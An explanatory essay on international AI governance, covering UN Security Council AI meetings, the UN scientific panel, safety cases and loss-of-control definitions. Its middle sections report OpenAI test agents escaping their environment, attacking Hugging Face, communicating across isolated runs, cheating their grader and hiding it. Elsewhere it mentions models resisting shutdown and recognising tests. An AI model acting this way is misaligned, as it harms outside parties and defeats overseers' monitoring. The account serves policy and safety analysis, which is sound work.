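Britain called the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit, while it held the Council's rotating presidency. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. One of the two outside experts, Jack Clark of Anthropic, said governments could not leave AI's development to companies. The other, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, raised the possibility of human extinction, but few of the diplomats pursued the subject of extreme risk.

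The second meeting, in December 2024, was mainly about war. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that armies were testing AI in current conflicts and that algorithms had reportedly helped choose targets. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Council there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk. Russia's delegate argued that the Council was the wrong place to discuss the subject.

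Yoshua Bengio briefed the third meeting, in September 2025. He said scientists still did not know how to design AI that would always follow instructions, and listed loss of human control as a risk alongside malicious use and the concentration of power. Most other speakers had different concerns. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* records that Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and that Slovenia's president described the wars in Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine as testing grounds for the military use of new technologies. The American representative dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation that endangered progress.

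| Meeting | Chair | Outside briefers | Main concerns | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Britain | Jack Clark, Zeng Yi | Misuse, weapons, repression | Zeng spoke of extinction |
| December 2024 | United States | Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun | Military use, disinformation | LeCun saw no existential risk in current AI |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi | Military use, unequal access | One of Bengio's three risks |
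| September 2026 | France | Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Clément Delangue | Risks from the most capable systems | The main subject |

Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece tried to keep the Security Council's attention on AI between the last two meetings. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement on AI that the four members issued on 31 December 2025. The other eleven members, including the United States and China, did not join them.

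### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote and no veto, created two bodies for AI on 26 August 2025, neither of which can make binding rules. Governments had promised both a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where all governments can discuss how to respond.

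The Panel has 40 members. The secretary-general's office invited applications, received more than 2,600 and proposed a list with no more than two people from any one country or institution. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The members serve as individuals. The first co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

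Governments gave the Panel a limited mandate to write annual reports on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and shorter briefs on new issues, all of which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It may cover only non-military AI, so it cannot study the weapons that had dominated the Security Council's meetings. UN staff support the Panel but do not direct its scientific work or approve its findings. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which covers much of the same science, but the General Assembly, not the governments that attended the AI summits, appointed the Panel's members.

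The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the Dialogue's first meeting in Geneva. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the report found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and said that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. The Panel also estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. At that rate, a system that can now do a task of one working day could do a task of eight working days one to two years from now. The Panel was less sure whether these gains would lead to broader economic growth.

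The Millennium Project (2026), a network of futures researchers that wants a UN convention on artificial general intelligence, quoted Bengio in May as saying that most Panel members were "much more worried about current harms" (inequality, human rights and the environment). He predicted that the Panel would mention deception by AI systems but not the loss of control it might lead to. The report did discuss loss of control. It was published a week before the worst of the OpenAI incident began, so the incident cannot explain why the members included that risk.

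Some critics doubt the Panel's independence from the AI industry. Byline Times, a British news outlet, reported that members had ties to funders of AI companies. The founding resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, and the rule against UN approval protects the Panel from government pressure. But neither safeguard removes a financial tie, and disclosure helps outsiders only if they can see the disclosures. The Panel has questioned the methods companies use to train AI agents, which is some evidence of its independence, though people who fund both AI companies and safety research might welcome alarming conclusions as much as reassuring ones.

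### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, suffered an unusually automated cyber-attack. It reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. The attackers turned out to be AI agents at OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the agents had attacked the infrastructure around their test and escaped from it.

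The trouble had begun in May. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, writes that OpenAI's agents were also involved that month in an incident at RubyGems, a site that distributes software to programmers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack on Hugging Face started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July:

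- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.
- **19 July:** one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, or one every 25 seconds on average. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert only on the eleventh day after the main attack started.

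No person directed the agents' individual steps. Besides breaking into other people's systems, the agents communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. They also cheated the program that graded their work and tried to hide it.

The immediate harm was limited. OpenAI first treated the incident as a security failure, but it says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it now thinks the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Most of the activity came from a highly capable, unreleased research model.

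OpenAI let outsiders check part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) quotes METR's statement that two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, worked at the company's offices for six days in total. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Six days is a short time for an investigation, and OpenAI decided what the visitors could see, but the victim had also kept its own records of the attack.

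### The Panel's reading

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on this incident, on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. It defined loss of control much as other policymakers do. In the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio lists three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together that summer in a real system rather than a laboratory.

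All three conditions were present in the events of July. OpenAI wanted to measure its agents' skill, but the agents tried to get good results by other means, like the cleaning robot that covers its camera. They were skilled enough to get past their network restrictions. The environment allowed it because the restrictions had gaps and nobody at OpenAI noticed for days. If any one of these conditions had been missing, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened.

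According to the Panel, the simplest lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. The Panel considers it a more serious possibility that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, better safeguards will help only until agents understand them well enough to plan around them.

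The press release goes further, stating that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The incident alone does not support such a broad claim. If OpenAI neglected ordinary precautions, the incident provides little evidence of how well good precautions would have worked. The Panel also has other evidence, including earlier research on misaligned agents. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached outsiders' systems during comparable tests.

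The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, or estimate how likely one is or when it might happen. A few incidents would be a poor basis for such an estimate, because nobody knows how many similar tests passed without trouble, and future agents will differ from those of 2026. But the Panel does not treat this uncertainty as reassurance. Although OpenAI stopped these agents once it had found them, a company might not be able to stop more capable ones.

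The brief contains no recommendations because the General Assembly asked for non-prescriptive work. The Panel describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, for example through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, and leaves governments to choose. It also notes that AI failures can cross borders, and that no single company or country sees enough of them to recognise every pattern. This is nevertheless an argument for sharing incident reports internationally, which the European and American state laws do not require.

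### Misaligned agents or careless managers

In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), the journalist Eoin Higgins argues that commentators panicked because they accepted the industry's story about powerful agents. In Higgins's view, OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly, and they followed a logical path to an outside server rather than "cheating" or "hacking".

The first half of this is close to the Panel's own view. The second half is a weaker objection than it seems, because alignment researchers have never claimed that a misaligned system behaves illogically. Reward hacking, for example, is a logical way to get a high score. The objection also leaves out the agents' efforts to hide what they had done.

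*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes a better criticism. It warns that the official inquiries into the incident, which include investigations by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states, could help the company defend itself if they focus on how the model behaved and neglect how managers designed its environment, because "the agent went rogue" sounds like an accident that nobody could have prevented.

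The Panel's three conditions can help answer this criticism, because people at OpenAI were responsible for all of them. They trained the model, chose to test its hacking skills and built the environment in which it ran. Calling the agents misaligned explains part of the failure without excusing anyone. But a headline about agents escaping leaves out the responsibility of the people involved, as did much of the public discussion.

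### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's presidency in September and called a meeting on "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, considered it the first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France thought the matter belonged there because AI makes expertise in cyber-attacks, biology and chemistry more accessible, including for harmful purposes. France therefore justified the meeting by the danger of misuse, which the Council is used to discussing, but much of the debate concerned the risks of AI systems even when nobody misuses them.

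Liberia's ambassador argued more broadly that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* began with the summer's incidents, in which, Bengio said, AI agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He said the AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solution, and excuse themselves by saying they are trapped in a race. He rejected the excuse: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." But he did not think governments should count on the companies to slow down.

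His proposals were much stricter than anything in the brief that his Panel had published two days earlier:

- Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and then that it is safe to deploy.
- Governments would license frontier AI, as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants.
- Developers would have to carry liability insurance.
- Countries would agree on a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one.

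Insurance would give developers a financial reason to be careful, because insurers would charge careless ones more. Cover for the worst cases may be hard to arrange, since no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe. Licensing depends on the independent experts having tests they can trust, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. An honest regulator might therefore have to refuse a licence even to a safe system, because nobody could show that it was safe. Bengio would probably accept that result, but the companies and the American government would not.

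The Panel may not prescribe policy, but Bengio, its co-chair, asked the Security Council for licensing, a specific and contested policy. Although he was speaking for himself, a government that dislikes licensing could use the speech to question the Panel's neutrality.

### Altman, Amodei and Delangue

The three company heads agreed that governments should act, but they proposed different measures. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of their proposals.

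Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, quick and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn one another. His own company would have had trouble meeting his standard in July, because it had failed for days to notice that its agents were attacking another firm.

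Amodei saw two main dangers, misuse and a loss of control if capabilities grow faster than developers can manage. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to assess frontier models and verify one another's promises, and agree on common tests for misuse and loss of control. They would also notify one another of incidents that matter for global security. Like arms control treaties, these agreements would be worth little if nobody could check compliance. Verification is harder for AI because a model is a file that its owner can copy and hide.

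Delangue, whose company had been the victim, was the least concerned with extinction. He proposed requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, so that others could learn from an attack. He argued that the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He also warned that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were human spread fear, and said neither should drive decisions. His remedy was more open-source AI. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in that remedy, just as Altman and Amodei have one in rules that their companies could afford to follow.

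These interests are one reason many people suspect that company warnings are advertising, since warning that a product might threaten humanity makes the product seem impressive and the company seem responsible. Bengio raised the suspicion himself, telling the Council that he understood the distrust, but that the behaviour was well documented and many independent experts had validated it.

That is a good answer about the events of the summer. Hugging Face had no reason to make OpenAI's model look powerful, and it announced the attack before anyone knew who was behind it. Companies also don't usually advertise by admitting that they hacked another firm and took days to notice. The answer works less well for forecasts, because a company can describe an incident accurately and still exaggerate what its next model will do, and no outside expert can check a prediction in advance.

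### The American and Chinese positions

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged that people were worried about control but said this was no reason to pause AI's development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He said international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", though the Center on International Cooperation notes that he did not reject dialogue itself. His position was milder than that of the American delegate in 2025, who had treated existential risk as a distraction. It was also consistent with Trump and Xi's confirmation of their channel for AI incidents the following day. The administration was willing to discuss loss of control with China but did not want a UN body to have authority over American companies.

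China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. He said AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity" and that large powers should not use it to pursue "digital hegemony". According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he also criticised countries that form exclusive technology blocs and force others to choose sides, a clear reference to American policy. He promoted a new intergovernmental organisation for AI cooperation that China has set up in Shanghai, and called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address AI's risks.

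Fu said that people must always keep the final decision in military uses of AI. China's domestic guidance is more specific about systems that escape control. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, reports that Chinese authorities had published a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework nine days earlier. Zhang also reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to speak, but according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), executives from only three companies spoke, none Chinese. The Council therefore heard from the victim of the summer's main incident and the company responsible for it, but not from the developers of the leading Chinese models.

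Several allies of the United States openly disagreed with it. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the company heads' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age. The meeting was a briefing, where members make statements but take no decisions, and the United States could have vetoed any binding measure.

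### The General Assembly and the November debate

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's General Debate, the annual session where national leaders address the General Assembly. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, before ChatGPT. The increase shows how ordinary the subject had become for governments, but not how many leaders were worried about loss of control. Many spoke about accountability or access to the technology. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the Ukrainian president, feared that AI would soon make decisions on the battlefield, and Trump said the United States would reject efforts to control the technology.

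Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" of the global discussion on AI but had not been "kicked out of the car yet".

The Security Council returned to AI on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying their risks, with credible and independent oversight. He wanted them to use the Panel for shared evidence and the Dialogue for negotiations. But the three dangers to peace he singled out were AI on the battlefield, AI-driven falsehoods and an "uncontrolled race" between companies and between countries. In two months, the emphasis had shifted back towards the subjects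 of the earlier meetings. The Global Dialogue, where governments could take up his proposal for common baselines, is due to meet next in New York in 2027.

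## How the questions of researchers and regulators changed

As alignment entered policy, philosophers' questions about what any capable machine would do turned into practical questions about particular models, which a company or regulator could try to answer. Officials have to make decisions about these models, often within weeks.

| Theoretical question | The question that governance made of it |
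|---|---|
| Would a capable agent resist being switched off? | What evidence shows that this model will not, and who checks it? |
| Whose intentions should a machine follow? | Has the developer explained how the model should behave, and does it behave that way? |
| Could a system behave well only while people are watching? | How well do this model's test results predict its behaviour in use? |
| How capable can a system become before nobody can control it? | At what threshold must the developer add safeguards or stop? |
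| Can people supervise a system that outperforms them? | Who monitors the developer's agents, and how soon would they notice a problem? |
| Could people recover from a loss of control? | Which incidents must a developer report, and what is the emergency plan? |

The practical question about switching off still concerns the behaviour that researchers feared, and the developer is now responsible for ruling it out. But the question is narrower than the original argument, which was that almost any sufficiently capable system would have an incentive to resist. Officials can learn little about the next model from evidence about the current one.

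Testers who ask whether a model behaves as its developer intends can compare its behaviour with those intentions. But the original question was whose intentions count, and this approach leaves that decision to the developer.

The question about test results still covers almost everything it originally did, because testers now face the problem in practice. It omits only the worst case, a system that deceives so well that no test reveals it.

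Thresholds preserve the link between capability and danger and let people agree in advance on what to do. They also give the false impression that somebody knows what level of capability is dangerous.

When people monitor AI systems, the theoretical question of how to supervise them becomes a practical one about staff, software and response times. OpenAI clearly needed to ask about response times in July 2026, when its first alert came days after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But a quick alert helps little if the people who receive it cannot understand what the system is doing.

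Incident reports and emergency plans help people learn from failures they survive, but do nothing about irreversible failures, the kind that worried Bostrom most.

### Safety cases

To answer the question about evidence, researchers have borrowed the safety case from engineering. An engineer states a claim, breaks it into arguments and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can see which part to dispute.

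*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* explains why alignment needs this approach. Most AI researchers want to show that a system can do something, and a good average score is enough for that. Someone who calls a model safe must show that something will not happen, even rarely, even if the model is hiding it. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. AI developers cannot calculate a comparable figure because they have no long accident record and their systems keep changing.

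Suppose a company wants an agent to write code on its internal systems for six months. Its claim is that the agent will not copy its own weights to an outside server in that time. It could support the claim with three arguments:

| Argument | Supporting evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is not capable of it | Engineers tell the agent to try, give it help and extra training, and it still fails | The agent fails on purpose, or a later version succeeds |
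| The agent can be trusted | It ignores realistic chances to escape, and its internal activity shows no sign of planning to | It recognises the tests |
| Safeguards would stop it | Experts who play the part of the agent cannot get the weights out | The agent finds a route that the experts missed |

Engineers test an agent's capability by asking it to misbehave. If it tries hard a thousand times and fails, that is good evidence that it can't. To test whether they can trust it, they must give it a chance to misbehave that it believes is real, without asking it to misbehave. If it behaves well a thousand times, it may only have recognised that it was being tested. Neither test can replace the other. An agent that escapes when asked is capable of escaping, but because it was following orders, the result doesn't show whether it would escape against them.

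Some invented numbers show how the arguments combine. Say the company puts the chance that the agent could carry out an escape at 5%, the chance that it would try at 5%, and the chance that the safeguards would fail at 30%. If these are independent, the overall risk is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.30, or about 1 in 1,300. Now suppose that a far more skilled version raises the first figure to 90%. The risk becomes about 1 in 74, although the agent is no more likely to try and the safeguards are no weaker. In reality the figures are probably not independent, since a more skilled agent would also be better at hiding its goals and getting past monitors.

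Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out an argument of this kind. The first of its eight main claims about misalignment is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic also claimed that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was "very unlikely" to exist without its knowledge. It was less confident that it could contain such a model, and thought it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent catastrophic harm. One way it said it might be wrong is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

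### Who checks the argument

Anthropic had published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe. The company also published two reviews of the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, a non-profit evaluator.

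Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then reviewed the August 2026 argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

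METR relied mainly on the argument that the model was not capable of carrying out a catastrophic plan. Anthropic's business is to make its models more capable, so that argument will not hold indefinitely. If a later model could carry out such a plan, Anthropic would need much better evidence that people could trust or contain it.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers would not normally learn about a review that a company had vetoed.

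METR had much more access for its next review, which concerned the risk from AI systems that do research and development themselves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Thresholds are supposed to settle in advance when a company must act, but here the company and a well-informed reviewer could disagree about whether its models had reached one. METR had been more critical of the previous edition, from February 2026. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

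Giving a reviewer more access did not necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but the redactions leave outsiders with METR's conclusion and few of the reasons for it.

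In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of verifying safety cases is premature. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, considers the companies' claims too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. Good results on alignment tests, for example, may mean only that training taught a model to do well on those tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to spend less time auditing finished arguments and more time producing new evidence, and to publish that evidence as fully as possible. Competitors could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could form their own views, and everyone could judge the quality of the investigators' work.

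Alignment researchers seldom check one another's work either. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. Only one person read the papers, so the result is a rough indication. The researchers did discuss their remaining uncertainties in nine of the ten papers.

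### The Alignment Project

Developers cannot supply evidence if nobody knows how to collect it. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The fund gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of roughly £450,000 each.

*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications, of which fewer than one in ten succeeded. The successful teams work in eight countries, on subjects including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for its work on "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. This research is much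 closer to the theoretical questions than a test of one company's latest model is.

The UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the partners. OpenAI later contributed about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total, and Microsoft also joined, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The companies are helping to pay for research into whether people can trust their products. This could give them some influence over which questions researchers ask, but the fund would be considerably smaller without them.

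At the launch, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most "urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". The UK government also argued that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust. Michelle Donelan had made much the same argument on the eve of the Bletchley summit. This argument helps explain why a government that passed no frontier AI law was willing to fund alignment research.

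### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists have also tried to agree on what to study first. The Singapore government brought researchers together in April 2025 and May 2026, and each meeting led to a report called the Singapore Consensus. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second report, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and several government institutes. Chinese researchers sat on the steering committee and helped write the report.

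In 2025 the researchers divided the field into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release. In 2026 they added "societal resilience", which means preparing society for failures and misuse that aren't prevented. They explained that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

They also gave new attention to three problems that had become more pressing in the intervening year. Testers need methods that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested. Developers need ways to protect models that anyone can download and alter. Companies increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so someone has to check that the supervising systems are reliable.

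A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, such as granting an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The researchers were now also writing for governments, so the main report sorts its research topics into policy areas, including biological security, child safety and loss of control, to help officials find the ones that concern them. The researchers acknowledged that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better research will achieve little unless companies have reasons to use it.

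### From uses to tendencies

Before 2023, officials who wrote rules for AI mostly asked what a system was for. The European Commission proposed strict duties for software that sorts job applications, and British ministers left each use to the regulator for its sector. This works well for a system with a single purpose, because regulators can tell from the purpose who might be harmed and which office should handle complaints. But a general-purpose agent might both sort job applications and rewrite a bank's software. If it tends to evade monitoring, it will have that tendency in both jobs, and the employer and the bank can do little to change it.

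The newer rules concern the model and its developer. The European code covers a model's tendencies, the companies at Seoul promised to set thresholds, and three American states have passed laws on incident reporting. Chinese guidance recommends ways to halt a system in an emergency. The AI Act still regulates uses of AI as well, which was the older concern.

Officials who want to prepare for a loss of control first have to define it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) compares existing definitions. The 2025 Singapore Consensus applies the term only when there is "no clear path to regaining control". The US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced covers a system that merely "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company lost control of them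 under the bill's definition but not under the Singapore one, because it could stop them once it had found them.

Other industries' definitions of "loss of control" offer little help. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in cybersecurity it can mean that someone has accessed personal data without permission.

Stix and colleagues plotted 12 scenarios from earlier research according to how severe the harm would be and how difficult it would be to stop. They then proposed three degrees:

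- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Its economic cost stays below the level at which American officials treat an event as a national one.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but still possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The attack on Hugging Face looks like a deviation. If an agent spread through the networks of hospitals and power companies for weeks, that would probably be a bounded loss of control. The distinction is useful because a minister can prepare for a bounded loss of control without taking a view on extinction.

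The scale has weaknesses. It uses economic cost to stand in for severity and persistence, and Stix and colleagues say its boundaries are inexact. They also leave out the gradual loss of human power because it is too uncertain, so the scale has no clear place for the passive loss of control described in the International AI Safety Report.

Because researchers understand models' capabilities and tendencies poorly, Stix and colleagues advise officials to focus on an agent's deployment context, affordances (the resources it can use) and permissions, which officials can assess without knowing the agent's goals. If an agent managed a hospital's supply of medicines, an official would first ask whether a mistake could spread to other hospitals through shared suppliers. The official would then ask what resources the agent can use, such as an internet connection it may not need, and finally what it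 is permitted to do, such as place an order without a pharmacist's approval.

Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military pressure to erode such limits. They think some systems will eventually have enough access to cause a serious loss of control if anything goes wrong. Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could trigger it, so governments would still need emergency plans even if researchers solved alignment.

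In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also looked for what they call a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They observe that AI safety researchers had largely treated the 2026 incidents as a crisis for alignment. The *Playbook* offers officials a way to act before the two communities settle that argument, because officials can restrict an agent's access whether its failures come from bad goals or bad security.

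### What OpenAI meant by "safety" and "policy"

The words companies use have changed along with the questions. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) traced the vocabulary of OpenAI's public writing from December 2015 to July 2025. Their main collection holds 424 articles from the company's website and 30 research publications that mention ethics. For comparisons across the company's whole output, they used 180 publications instead of the 30.

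Some of their yearly counts for the website articles are:

| Word | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or safety | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

As the word "safety" spread, it came to cover management and compliance as well as experiments. In the early years, it appeared in phrases about concrete technical problems. Its use peaked in 2019, largely because of Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for training and testing learning systems. By 2023 and 2024, OpenAI was writing about safety risks and a safety and security committee.

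The meaning of "policy" changed even more. In 2017, OpenAI mostly used the word in its machine learning sense, the rule by which a system chooses its next action. By 2024, the word often meant a usage policy or a proposal to government.

The counts aren't adjusted for how much OpenAI published, so part of the increase may reflect more material on its website. Comparing two words in the same year avoids this problem. The company used "safe" or "safety" about as often as "alignment" in 2022, but 17 times as often in 2024. Similarly, OpenAI first filed its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" under "Safety & Alignment", and later under "Safety" alone.

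Only 16 of the 424 articles mention ethics, and one of them does only because it gives a new executive's former title, chief ethics and compliance officer at Uber. The share is higher among the 180 research publications, at 17%. Wilfley and colleagues see evidence of "ethics washing", meaning that a company uses ethical language for its reputation without accepting limits on what it does. Their counts alone don't establish this, since a company may work on bias or privacy under another name, or write "ethics" constantly without working on either. The study does show which subjects OpenAI preferred to present to the public, and that "safety" became the usual heading for them.

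### Who counts as an AI safety researcher

Philosophers dispute what counts as AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that it is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They write that many people in the field would agree if asked, but in practice often reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems or treat it as a branch of safety engineering. These narrower uses make work on bias, privacy and misinformation seem marginal.

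The dispute matters to governments because the boundary of a field affects whom officials invite as experts. Under the simple definition, the organisers of the Bletchley summit would have had less reason to leave out so many researchers who study present harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want each proposal judged on its merits, whichever community it comes from. This is fair, but a minister with a limited budget would still need a way to compare a certain, modest harm with an unlikely catastrophe.

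### Whether the argument for power-seeking AI is strong enough

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that policy interest in existential risk has outrun the argument for it. Thorstad, a philosopher, cites the Bletchley summit and California's SB 1047 as signs of a concern that needs "a correspondingly strong argument". The usual argument starts from Bostrom's observation that systems with very different aims would all benefit from resources and from staying switched on. Thorstad separates three claims within it:

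1. Power would help a system achieve almost any goal.
2. Many systems will therefore seek some power.
3. Many systems will seek so much power that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future.

Only the third claim supports fear of a catastrophe, and it does not follow from the other two. Thorstad could achieve many goals with money but would not rob a bank to get it, even if escape were certain, because other people and the rule of law matter too.

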